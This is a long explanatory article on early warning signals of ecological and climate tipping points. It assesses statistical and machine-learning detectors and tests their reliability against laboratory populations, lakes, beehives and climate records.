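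Bursts of daily measurements avoid both problems, because the measurements within a burst are close enough together to catch the recovery and the bursts are far enough apart for conditions to have changed. This method produced false alarms as rarely as the sliding window did. Dividing the 1,000 measurements among eight bursts instead of two made each burst shorter, which reduced the share of runs with a warning by 8 per cent for variance and 12 per cent for autocorrelation. More bursts bring the warning earlier, so the right number depends on whether a late warning or a missed one would do more harm.

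Delecroix and colleagues also reanalysed the record of one patient who rated his moods up to ten times a day for 239 days, while his antidepressant dose was gradually reduced in a double-blind design. His depressive symptoms shifted sharply on day 127, and the variance of his negative feelings had risen beforehand (P = 0.01). Ratings from just two 12-day bursts, two months apart, would also have shown the rise. This is encouraging for patients, but the researchers placed the bursts knowing when the relapse came. The falling dose also gave them a reason to expect a steady loss of resilience, and there is no such reason for most patients.

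Measuring in bursts relies on resilience declining gradually between them. It can miss a sudden loss in that time, and a seasonal cycle can make two bursts differ even when recovery time hasn't changed. Bursts also can't strengthen a weak signal. In a complex simulation of the Atlantic circulation's collapse, both the full record and the bursts gave only weak signals.

### Detectors that learn

Variance and autocorrelation use only a small part of the information in a record. Very different systems obey nearly the same equations close to a given type of bifurcation, so a neural network trained on many simulated collapses might recognise an approaching collapse in a system that was not in its training data. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) built such a classifier in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*. They trained it on a wide range of possible models, so it needs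 no data on past collapses of the system under study. They report that it detects more approaching transitions than the generic indicators and raises fewer false alarms. It also predicts some features of the state beyond the tipping point, which variance and autocorrelation cannot do.

Others have extended the approach. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues trained a network on simple theoretical models and tested it on observed climate shifts and population collapses (*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, 2022). Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues covered systems that change in steps, such as a heart from one beat to the next (*Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, 2023). Zhuge, Li and Chen aimed to predict when the tipping point will come, including from measurements taken at irregular intervals (*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence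 of tipping points*, 2025).

A classifier of this kind assumes that the real system resembles something in its training set, whether a stable example or a collapse. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such classifiers remain prone to false alarms on unfamiliar cases. They also find it unclear what a probability of 1 can mean well before the tipping point, since outside conditions could still change course. The analyst's choices also still affect the results. *Deep learning for tipping points* (Dablander and Bury, 2022) showed that the 2021 classifier can behave in unintended ways, and it stresses how much data preparation matters.

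Collapses caused by rapid change require a different warning signal. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) simulated rapid change and found that autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not the system tipped. They instead fitted a simplified model to the system's behaviour and the changing outside conditions together, and tracked how badly the model fitted. The misfit grew much more in the runs that tipped. This method requires a good record of the outside conditions as well as of the system.

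In *Tipping point forecasting in nonstationary dynamics on function spaces*, Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2026) train a network only on the period before any tipping point, so their method needs no examples of collapse. They use the network to forecast the system step by step, and check each step against a physical law that the real system must obey, such as the conservation of mass. The network has learned only the old regime, so they expect its forecasts to start breaking the law where that regime ends. They take the first time at which the violation exceeds a threshold as the predicted tipping point.

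The threshold is based on the network's errors on ordinary data from before the tipping point. With n calibration samples, the measured distribution of these errors is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose an analyst accepts a false alarm rate of 7 per cent and sets δ at 0.05. With 1,000 samples, the measured distribution could be off by 4.3 percentage points, so the threshold must be above 97.3 per cent of the measured errors instead of 93 per cent. With fewer than about 380 samples, this bound cannot guarantee the 7 per cent rate at any threshold.

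In a simplified model of low clouds that break up as carbon dioxide rises, the method used mass conservation alone to predict the tipping point 2.45 years ahead, with an error of 0.03 years. It also predicted when a simulated wing would stall, in some tests after training only on a smoother flow. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues found the traditional indicators unreliable on these systems.

All of these tests used simulations. The guarantee limits false alarms on data like the calibration data, but not missed collapses, since a forecast can conserve mass perfectly and still be wrong. The method also needs a law that the system obeys closely enough for a small violation to be meaningful. Air and water have such laws, but it is hard to name one for a fishery or a market.

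## How to judge a warning

A statistically significant trend is one that a stable system would rarely produce. But someone deciding whether to act on it needs to know how likely a collapse is now that the trend has appeared. That depends on how often such trends appear before collapses, how often they appear without one, and how common collapses are.

### Hits and false alarms

A signal's sensitivity is the share of collapsing systems in which it appears. Its false-alarm rate is the share of systems that don't collapse in which it appears. Both depend on how strong a trend must be to count as a warning.

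Suppose an observer has computed Kendall's τ for the variance in each of nine lakes. The four that later collapsed scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the five that stayed clear scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. If any τ above 0.55 counts as a warning, the sensitivity is 3/4 and the false-alarm rate is 1/5. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches all four collapses but raises the false-alarm rate to 3/5.

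A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A worthless signal gives a diagonal line, because every threshold flags the same share of collapsing and stable systems. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for such a signal and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing system scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. The collapsing lake scores higher in 15 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC here is 0.75.

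Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, drew these curves for three records: a simulated population (40 measurements), a laboratory tank of water fleas that experimenters were driving towards a crash (16 measurements), and an Antarctic ice-core record leading up to an abrupt climate shift (121 measurements). They fitted two models to each record, one stable and one heading for a fold, then simulated 500 new records from each model and checked how well a rising variance separated the two groups.

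| Record | Collapses caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 93% |

Chance alone would give 5 and 90 per cent, so rising variance was almost useless as a warning for the water fleas and the ice core. The conditions were favourable, because every simulated collapse was a fold that the system approached steadily.

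Boettiger and Hastings did better by comparing how well the two models fitted each record. With 5 per cent false alarms, this caught 61, 34 and 100 per cent of the collapses. But the simulated records came from the same two models, an advantage the comparison would not have in the field.

### What a signal does to the odds

The ROC curve does not depend on how common collapse is. Suppose 50 systems in 1,000 are near collapse, and the signal appears in 70 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. It then appears in 35 systems near collapse and 285 others, so only about 11 per cent of the systems with a signal are near collapse. Of the 680 systems without a signal, 15 are near collapse, or about 2 per cent.

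The signal multiplies the odds of collapse by its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, a ratio of 2.3 here. The chance of collapse after a signal therefore also depends on the starting odds. If 1 per cent of systems were near collapse, the signal would raise the chance to about 2 per cent, and if 20 per cent were, it would raise it to 37 per cent. Significant results in medicine depend on the starting odds in the same way. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which the risk that a result is a false positive is 26 per cent if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand, and 76 per cent if it had a 1 in 10 chance.

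Whether an 11 per cent chance of collapse is enough to act on depends on the ratio of the loss from collapse to the loss from acting. If acting always prevents the collapse, it is worthwhile when that ratio is more than about 9. Without a signal, the ratio has to be more than about 45. The signal therefore changes the decision only when the ratio is between about 9 and 45. If acting works only half the time, both limits double.

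Weak evidence can justify strong action. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* compares a suspect who shares a DNA trait with many other people to a patient with a positive but uncertain test for a deadly infectious disease. With the same numbers in both cases, the evidence would be too weak to convict the suspect but enough to justify quarantining the patient.

The threshold should also depend on the stakes. If 50 in 1,000 systems in the table's simulated population are again near collapse, a strict threshold catches 12.5 of them on average and causes 47.5 false alarms, while a lenient one catches 45 and causes 465.5. If a collapse costs 10 times as much as acting, the strict threshold saves the equivalent of 65 actions, and the lenient one loses about 60. If a collapse costs 30 times as much, the lenient threshold saves about 840 and the strict one only 315. The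 lenient threshold becomes the better choice when a collapse costs about 14 times as much as acting. A common rule picks the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect detection with no false alarms, but it ignores the stakes, so it may give the wrong threshold for the person who has to act.

The base rate is often the least certain number in the calculation. A lake manager can count how many similar lakes have turned murky, but there is only one Atlantic circulation. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest estimating the base rate from simulations, records of past climates or expert judgement, none of which gives a precise figure.

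### Testing a signal only on collapses

A prosecutor commits the prosecutor's fallacy by confusing the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In an example from *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), a thief with red hair and brown eyes steals a purse in a city of two million people. Two hundred residents fit that description, and the police charge one who lives near the scene. Only about 1 innocent person in 10,000 would match, so the match sounds damning. But from the description alone, the chance that he is the thief is 1 in 200.

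In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings argue that researchers commit a version of this fallacy when they test warning signals on historical records chosen because they ended in collapse. Some of those collapses may have happened by chance in systems that were not approaching a tipping point.

To find out what such records look like, they simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size and otherwise returns to a healthy level. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching. In 266 runs, the population fell below the threshold by chance. (The paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger figure fits its statement that about 1 per cent of runs collapsed.) For each of the 266, they computed the trends in variance and autocorrelation over the 500 time points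 before the collapse. Many of these trends were much stronger than those in runs that had not collapsed.

A healthy population tends to return to its equilibrium, so it usually crosses the threshold only if several chance losses follow in quick succession. Measurements taken during that fall are similar to each other and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the eventual collapse of these populations doesn't make the signal right, because each population was still likely to recover when the warning would have been issued. An analyst can't fix this by cutting the final fall out of the record, because nobody knows exactly where the equilibrium is, and in a system that really is approaching a fold, the equilibrium is moving.

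They also fitted a model of an approaching fold to the same 266 records and found no sign of one in any of them, but they don't claim that this method is immune to the fallacy. The reliable solution is to run an experiment on many copies of the system and count every copy, whether or not it collapses. Where experiments are impossible, Du Plessis and colleagues recommend testing the warning on simulated records that include both outcomes. A test on collapses alone can't measure the false-alarm rate, and chance collapses make the warning look more sensitive than it is.

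### Shocks that resemble one another

Slowly varying shocks can look like slow recovery even in a system that recovers as fast as ever. Suppose that, from one measurement to the next, the system keeps a share φ of its displacement and each shock keeps a share ρ of the shock before it. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the record is then

(φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ).

If φ stays at 0.5, the true recovery time is always 1.4 sampling intervals. But an analyst who assumes that the shocks are independent would get these results as ρ grows:

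| Persistence of shocks ρ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Apparent recovery time | Variance compared with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

The apparent recovery time has quadrupled although the system has not changed. The variance has nearly doubled too, even though the shocks are no larger on average, so checking that both signals rise doesn't rule out this error. Persistent shocks make recovery look slow, but they create a trend only when their persistence changes. Chekroun and Lucarini include such changes among the documented ways that the method fails. The usual surrogates assume constant conditions, so they don't guard against this error.

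A more complex fit can estimate both φ and ρ, but the formula stays the same if the two are swapped. The analyst might learn that one of them is 0.5 and the other has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, without knowing which belongs to the system. To find out, they must either get a separate record of the shocks, such as the weather over a lake, or disturb the system on purpose and time its recovery.

*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transition. A stricter significance test would not help with these systems, because the signal does not arise by chance.

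### A warning needs a time limit

Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can score a warning that has no time horizon. If a forecaster says a lake will collapse eventually, no number of years without a collapse proves them wrong. If they say it will collapse within ten years, anyone can check the forecast after ten years, and checking many such forecasts gives a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate.

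Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, show how to build such a forecast for a fold. They extend a line through recent values of k², the square of the recovery rate, only to the end of the forecast horizon. If the line falls below a chosen threshold by then, they forecast a collapse. Suppose k² is 1 and falls by 0.1 a year. With a threshold of zero, a five-year forecast gives no warning, because k² would still be 0.5, but a fifteen-year forecast does. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would produce a warning in the five-year forecast too, but it would also produce more false alarms.

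One study tested forecasts that extend a fitted line, using simulations in which an outside condition rose smoothly from 0 and stopped at either 1 or 3, with the fold at 2. It scored the forecasts on 100 runs that tipped and 100 that did not, and found that the method can work well when conditions change steadily in one direction. The method fails when the trend does not continue, however well the line fits the past.

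One such failure involves a slow system that influences a fast one. If the slow system tips, it quickly changes the conditions for the fast system, which may tip too. Ashwin and colleagues found that warnings for the fast system typically appear only while the slow one is tipping, so decades of gradual change beforehand may give no useful warning of the second collapse.

A correct warning can also come too late. Suppose a town needs two years to agree on cutting the phosphorus that flows into its lake and four years to build the treatment plant. A warning five years before the collapse counts as a success on the ROC curve but won't save the lake, unless the town can lower phosphorus quickly enough after the tipping point to reverse the change. The warning may still help the town find another source of drinking water. Du Plessis and colleagues say that the value of a warning depends on which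 actions are available and how long they take. If an action has no drawbacks, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If false alarms are expensive or make people ignore later warnings, the forecast has to be more reliable. People with different options may need different thresholds and horizons for the same lake.

### Ranking systems without a date

Defenders of the method reply that it can be useful without predicting when a collapse will happen. If slower recovery means lower resilience, an observer can rank systems by recovery speed and protect the least resilient first.

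This is a good argument when there are many similar systems and a fixed budget. Suppose an agency manages 200 lakes, 10 of which are near collapse, and can afford to treat 20. If it chooses at random, it will treat one of the 10 on average. The signal from the earlier example appears in 70 per cent of lakes near collapse and 30 per cent of the others, so 64 lakes would show it, 7 of them near collapse. If the agency chose at random from those 64, it would treat 2.2 of the 10 on average, more than twice as many.

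Ranking lakes by recovery time alone works only if the lakes are comparable. A large, deep lake may recover more slowly than a small pond even when it is in no danger, so the ranking could put the wrong lake first. Ranking lakes by how much each has slowed avoids some of this problem but requires a longer record for every lake.

A ranking also needs testing. A natural measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the ranking puts a collapsing system above a stable one. But computing it requires deciding how long to wait before calling a system stable, so the test still depends on a time horizon. Ashwin and colleagues are sceptical of giving up on prediction altogether, which they say "somewhat defeats the utility" of an early warning. Their objection is strongest when there is only one system to watch, because there is nothing to rank it against and the person in charge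 still has to decide whether to act now.

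## Lakes, laboratory populations and beehives

Ecologists can push a flask of cells, and occasionally a whole lake, towards collapse and record exactly what they did. Elsewhere they must rely on existing records. The warning signal is clear in the flasks, visible in a few deliberately disturbed lakes and shores, and close to useless in most ordinary monitoring data.

### Populations in the laboratory

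Strong light damages cyanobacteria, the microbes that turned Lake Veluwe murky. Cells in a dense population partly protect one another by shading. If the light kills some, the rest get more light and more die, a reinforcing feedback. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) used this feedback to push a laboratory population past a critical light level. Along the way, they disturbed the population slightly and timed its recovery. Recovery slowed over a wide range of conditions as the light approached the critical level. The autocorrelation of the population's natural small fluctuations also rose, so both the active and passive methods detected the approaching threshold.

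Veraart and colleagues concluded that chance fluctuations make it impossible to predict when the collapse will come, and that the signal is better suited to ranking systems broadly from resilient to fragile. A later experiment on light-stressed cyanobacteria, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, confirmed that the population had two alternative states. The cells also adapted during the experiment, which simple models leave out, and this changed the behaviour that the theory predicted.

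Experiments on yeast were a more complete test because the researchers located the tipping point itself. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so they share the resulting sugar with their neighbours and grow about 40 per cent faster at medium densities than at low ones. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium every day. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved 1 part in 750, so a culture had to multiply 750-fold in a day to maintain its density. Cultures that started above a critical density did so, and sparser ones died out.

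They repeated the procedure with eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, every culture settled at a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, whether a culture survived depended on its starting density. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density needed for survival rose, until the two met at a fold, beyond which every culture died.

Once the cultures had settled, the researchers followed at least 46 of them at each dilution factor for five days. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose more than fourfold because the mean was also falling. The autocorrelation time, over which a fluctuation fades, rose from less than 2 days to more than a week. In theory, the standard deviation grows as the square root of the recovery time, so an increase from 2 days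 to 7 should multiply it by about 1.9, which agrees well with the measured increase. Other researchers had proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, as a warning, but it showed no consistent change.

The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution factor of around 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly only above 1,200. Dai and colleagues describe the growth in fluctuations as coming well before the fold, but how early it came depends on the scale. At 1,000, 44 per cent of the range from 250 to 1,600 was left. A culture needs about 8.0 doublings a day to keep up with the dilution at 250 and 10.6 at 1,600, and on that scale only a quarter of the range was left.

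In a separate test, the researchers put salt in the medium for one day, at dilution factors between 250 and 825. Cultures at the low factors recovered and those at the higher ones went extinct. All of these factors lie below the level at which the fluctuations grew noticeably, so the cultures had lost the ability to survive this shock before the statistical signals would have shown much. Waiting for variance to rise is therefore risky when the main concern is large shocks.

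Using many identical cultures made the measurement far easier than it would be in nature. Following 46 cultures for five days gives 230 daily measurements under constant conditions, which would take more than seven months with a single culture. The researchers could also subtract each day's average across all the cultures. This removes the effects of anything that influenced them all, such as a warm day in the laboratory, and avoids the usual problem of smoothing away the signal along with the trend.

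In nature, conditions usually worsen while people are watching, and Drake and Griffen (2010) reproduced this in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*. They gradually worsened conditions for some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept conditions constant for others. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching tipping point as early as 110 days (about eight generations) beforehand. The populations in constant conditions did not show the same pattern.

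Dai and colleagues point out that the water fleas probably went through a transcritical bifurcation, in which the population dwindles to nothing without a sudden crash. They add that neither the water-flea experiment nor the one on cyanobacteria located its tipping point directly. One of the water-flea populations also supplied the 16 measurements on which Boettiger and Hastings found rising variance to be no better than chance. The two results are compatible, since a group of populations can show a clear average difference that is invisible in any one of them, but a fishery manager has only one population to monitor.

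### Whole lakes and stretches of shore

Peter Lake, a small lake near the border between Wisconsin and Michigan, used to be full of minnows. They ate the water fleas that graze on algae, and they ate most newly hatched largemouth bass, which kept their main predator scarce. The lake is also stable when bass are plentiful, because they eat enough minnows for young bass to survive and for water fleas to clear the water.

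Stephen Carpenter's team set out to tip the lake from the first state to the second. Quanta Magazine's *Nature’s Critical Warning System* describes how they added 12 bass to the 39 already there, 15 more a year later, and another 15 the month after. The bass ate minnows and drove the rest to the shoreline, more hatchlings survived, and in 2010 the bass population passed 1,000. The researchers took daily measurements for three summers, including counts of the minnows in 60 traps. The day-to-day variance in those counts rose as the lake approached its transition.

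Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) reported the experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. They also monitored an undisturbed neighbouring lake over the same period. Warning signals were evident in Peter Lake more than a year before the change in its food web was complete. This is the best-known lead time in the field, but it is measured to the end of the transition. Nobody knows on which day the lake passed its tipping point, so part of that year may have come too late to stop the change. Reversing it afterwards was hardly practical, since restoring the minnows would probably have required fish poison.

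Weather is unlikely to have caused the signal, because the neighbouring lake had the same weather. But a comparison of only two lakes can't rule out a cause peculiar to Peter Lake. The result also depended on what the researchers chose to measure, and they knew beforehand which fish would decline.

*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace, Batt and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment in which the group acted on the warning. They slowly added nutrients to Peter Lake to bring on a bloom of algae, and stopped when the indicators reached a limit they had set in advance. Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH then dropped quickly to levels like those in a lake that had received no nutrients. A third lake, which the researchers continued to enrich, had a large bloom.

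The Peter Lake experiment comes closer than any other ecological test to showing that the signal is useful, because researchers stopped adding nutrients in response to it and the algae then declined. It does not give a lead time, though, because once the nutrients stopped, no one could learn when the lake would have tipped. The algae had also already begun to multiply, which is why Pace and colleagues call the result a reversal. And the experiment had no comparison lake where the nutrients were stopped simply because someone saw the algae increase, so it leaves open whether variance and autocorrelation gave better guidance than looking at the water.

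The researchers also controlled the cause completely and could shut it off in a day. Lake Veluwe took 17 years to clear completely after its managers cut the phosphorus. Pace and colleagues recommend that managers reduce nutrients before any warning appears. Carpenter told Quanta Magazine that much more research was needed to separate real warnings from false alarms, and he warned others not to try this themselves in the meantime.

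On a shoreline, researchers can repeat an experiment by degrading several small patches and leaving the rest alone. Lisandro Benedetti-Cecchi and his team did this on a Mediterranean coast where miniature forests of seaweed compete with a low turf. The closer they pushed patches of forest to the point where turf takes over, the longer the forest took to recover. Nature Today reports a similar result from salt marshes in the Netherlands and the United States, where both field experiments and series of aerial photographs showed measurable slowing. This evidence is more convincing than a trend in variance because the researchers measured recovery from damage directly, in the wild.

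Warning signals can be measured over distance instead of time. Dai, Korolev and Gore note that signals based on time series require long observation, while large-scale spatial data are easier to get, and they used connected yeast populations to test spatial signals. On the Mediterranean shore, Benedetti-Cecchi's team measured how far from a turf-dominated area the forest becomes healthy again, and found that this distance grew near the tipping point. A single set of photographs might show the distance, whereas detecting a trend in autocorrelation would take years.

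### Ordinary monitoring records

Most lakes are sampled only every week or two, without experiments. Researchers at the Netherlands Institute of Ecology checked whether warnings had preceded known shifts in five well-studied freshwater systems, as Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, reported. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) published the results in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*. Most of the five systems showed some signal, in some cases long before the shift, but the four indicators tested seldom agreed. Because all five systems had shifted, the study could not measure false alarms. With four indicators to choose from, it is also not very surprising that most records contained a signal somewhere.

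Gsell and colleagues concluded that people need to know the mechanism behind a shift to choose what to monitor. That fits what happened at Peter Lake, where Carpenter's team knew to count the minnows.

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plankton records from lakes around the world, covering microscopic algae and the animals that eat them. Few of the abrupt changes looked like critical transitions, and the algae and the animals in the same lake often changed in different ways. Most early warning indicators did no better than chance at predicting the changes. Methods that combine several variables did slightly better than those that use one, a recent machine-learning classifier did poorly, and the results depended heavily on how the analyst had prepared the data.

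The finding that few changes were critical transitions matters more than the poor scores. If most abrupt changes in lakes have some other cause, better statistics won't make the method work. Jeff Gore, who led the yeast experiments, told MIT News that tipping points are a reasonable explanation of sudden changes in the wild but that it is very hard to prove they are the cause. O'Brien and colleagues go further and argue that ecologists should begin to move away from the idea of critical transitions when predicting abrupt change.

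Their study does not contradict the experiments. In the flask and Peter Lake experiments, researchers chose a system with a known reinforcing feedback and pushed it steadily in the direction that weakens it, whereas lake records contain all kinds of change, with many causes acting at once. Even in yeast, Gore's group found that certain combinations of environmental influences can suppress the signal.

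### Ten beehives

Proverbio and colleagues could compare colonies that died with colonies that lived. Their 2018 data come from two groups of five hives, 4 kilometres apart, in northern Italy. Beekeepers treated one group against *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite, and left the other infested. All five treated colonies survived the winter, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. A probe in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Healthy bees keep the hive at about 35 degrees in summer, so the researchers used temperature as a proxy for colony strength.

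They removed the seasonal trend and computed each indicator using only the data available up to each date, as a beekeeper would have to. They then used the AUC to measure how well a trend in the indicator separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
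|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not computed | 0.48 |

An earlier study had proposed the daily minimum as a promising indicator, but it did no better than guessing here. The mean did best on both sets of data. Proverbio and colleagues say this result is weak because ten hives are very few. With four collapses and six survivors, the AUC of a worthless signal would typically fall about 0.19 above or below 0.5 by chance. Every score in the table lies within that range, so the data can't show that variance is worse than guessing or that the mean is better. They do make a strong signal, with an AUC of about 0.9, unlikely.

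Another problem with the design is that the mites and the collapses coincided in nine hives out of ten, and the two groups stood in different places. If an indicator had separated the groups well, nobody could have told whether it had detected an approaching collapse, an infestation, or a difference in location.

Proverbio and colleagues also tested how early a warning could come. They used the trend in mean temperature, chose the threshold that worked best on these same hives, and recorded the first date on which each hive's trend stayed above it for at least five days. In one hive that collapsed, the 20-minute data gave a warning on 24 August, 25 days before its temperature pattern changed abruptly. In another, the warning came 11 days after the change. But all six surviving hives also triggered warnings. With daily averages, the same procedure flagged all six survivors and missed two of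 the four colonies that died, and the earliest warning came from a healthy hive.

The researchers suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful if it leads a beekeeper to take preventive action. They also see some hope in the finding that warnings in healthy hives tended to come closer to the autumn change in temperature. This seems generous, because an alarm that goes off in every hive doesn't help the beekeeper choose which to treat, and a beekeeper who plans to treat them all doesn't need an alarm.

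### Why the hives gave so little warning

In models of a bee colony, recovery slows before the collapse. To see whether anyone could detect this, Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony at ten steadily higher death rates of its foraging bees and checked how much data they needed to find a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation. A year was not enough at any sampling interval. Significant trends appeared after about 1,600 days, which the paper describes as roughly four years. However, the simulation ran for 1,600 days at each of the ten death rates, so the method actually needed almost 44 years of data. But colonies with mites can collapse within one or two years.

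The difficulty is that no statistic can estimate recovery well from one year of data when a colony is close to collapse. Under the paper's equations and settings, recovery time is about 75 days when foragers die at a rate of 0.25 per day, about 130 days at 0.30, and more than three years at 0.35, just short of the collapse at 0.355. One year of data therefore covers about five recovery times at the lowest death rate but less than a third of one at the highest. The paper gives rates that correspond to recovery times of 13 and 18 days at the two ends of this range, but these don't follow from its equations, where recovery time grows without limit as collapse approaches.

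The colony in the model shrinks steadily from about 7,400 bees to about 260, which a simple count would show. Proverbio and colleagues give this decline as one reason why mean temperature did best.

Temperature, though, is a poor substitute for a count of the bees. Between August and October, four hives lost bees while their temperature stayed steady. Later in the autumn, three hives cooled although their colonies were stable or growing. Bees work to keep the temperature constant, so a colony may be able to shrink considerably before its temperature changes. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, the researchers measured cell density, the quantity that was about to collapse.

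The disturbances were also of the wrong kind, because the fluctuations in hive temperature were strongly persistent from the start. This made one indicator useless. As a system's recovery slows, slow fluctuations should come to dominate its record, and a standard measure of this should rise from about 0 to about 2. In nearly all the hives it was already close to 2 before the autumn change. Some of the sharpest jumps in variance and autocorrelation can be attributed to somebody handling the sensors, because they happened at the same time.

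Conditions probably also changed too quickly. Food shortages, bad weather and a worsening infestation can raise the death rate within weeks, much faster than the colony recovers. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by holding each dilution factor fixed until the yeast population had stabilized.

More frequent readings would not solve most of these problems. Proverbio and colleagues recommend measuring the strength of the colony itself more often, or measuring the death rate directly. At present, that requires a trained observer to inspect every comb in the hive after dark, which happened about once a month in the Italian study.

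## Climate records

Researchers have no second Earth for comparison and cannot rerun its climate history, so they look for slow recovery in ice cores, sea-floor mud and old temperature readings.

### Eight ancient shifts

Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, examined eight climate shifts. The oldest is the change from a tropical Earth to one with ice caps about 34 million years ago. The most recent turned North Africa from savanna with scattered lakes into desert about 5,000 years ago. The other six are the ends of four ice ages and two sudden warmings that occurred as the most recent ice age was ending.

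"Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change" (Dakos et al., 2008) examined records of eight abrupt climate shifts. The researchers cut each record off before the shift began, interpolated the values to even spacing, subtracted a smoothed curve and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window. The autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts, with Kendall's τ between 0.17 and 0.83.

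The researchers' own test with surrogate data weakens the eight-out-of-eight result. The three strongest trends were very unlikely to be due to chance, and they came from the only records with more than 450 data points. The researchers concede that about half of the eight trends may well have arisen by chance. The North African record has only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart, and its autocorrelation was negative for part of the time, which no recovery rate can produce.

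Dakos and colleagues also combined the eight results into one test and got a P-value of 0.003. This makes it very unlikely that all eight trends arose by chance, but some of them may have, because three strong trends alone could produce such a value.

Every record also ends in a shift, so the study can't give a false-alarm rate. Dakos and colleagues did not pick the shifts by how well the method worked on them, which avoids one kind of bias. They saw similar rises when they applied the method to three climate models that they pushed slowly across a known threshold.

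Greenland warmed abruptly many times during the last ice age, in jumps known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) looked for warnings before these jumps in a high-resolution ice core from North Greenland and found none, as Lenton (2012) recounts in *Climate bifurcation during the last deglaciation*. They attributed the jumps to random fluctuations, which can tip a system without slowing beforehand.

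One of the jumps, the Bølling warming, is also among the eight shifts in the 2008 study. The Bølling trend was one of those that chance could explain, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The missing signal does not prove that noise caused the jumps, because a real approach to a fold can go undetected in a noisy record.

Even where the slowing is real, it does not show when a shift will happen. Scheffer explained in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008) that the ancient climate kept slowing up to each shift, and that in practice it is difficult to say how close the shift is. His group also cautioned that ice caps and ocean heat may show no slowing on a scale of centuries, because carbon dioxide is now rising fast compared with their response.

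### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps it sink by making it denser. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, less water sinks, and the circulation weakens further. This feedback is the main reason to suspect a tipping point. Some climate models, but not all, have a second, much weaker state of the circulation. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, expressed medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse before 2100.

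Direct measurements of the current began only in 2004, so researchers use fingerprints, which are quantities with longer records that should vary with the current's strength. The most common one is the sea-surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of circling currents south of Greenland, minus the global average. This patch of ocean has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed, and a weaker flow of heat from the south is one possible cause.

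In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021), Niklas Boers looked for slowing in these fingerprints, using temperature records that start in 1871 and salinity records that start in 1900. To avoid mistaking persistent weather for slow recovery, he estimated the recovery rate with a method that lets the persistence of the shocks change over time. The rate fell significantly towards zero in both the temperature and salinity fingerprints.

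Early climate readings are sparse, and dataset compilers either leave the gaps or fill them with estimates. Both choices can distort the warning signal. If gaps remain, later averages draw on more readings than earlier ones, which lowers the variance of the averages over time. One salinity dataset fills gaps partly by carrying earlier values forward, which changes the autocorrelation.

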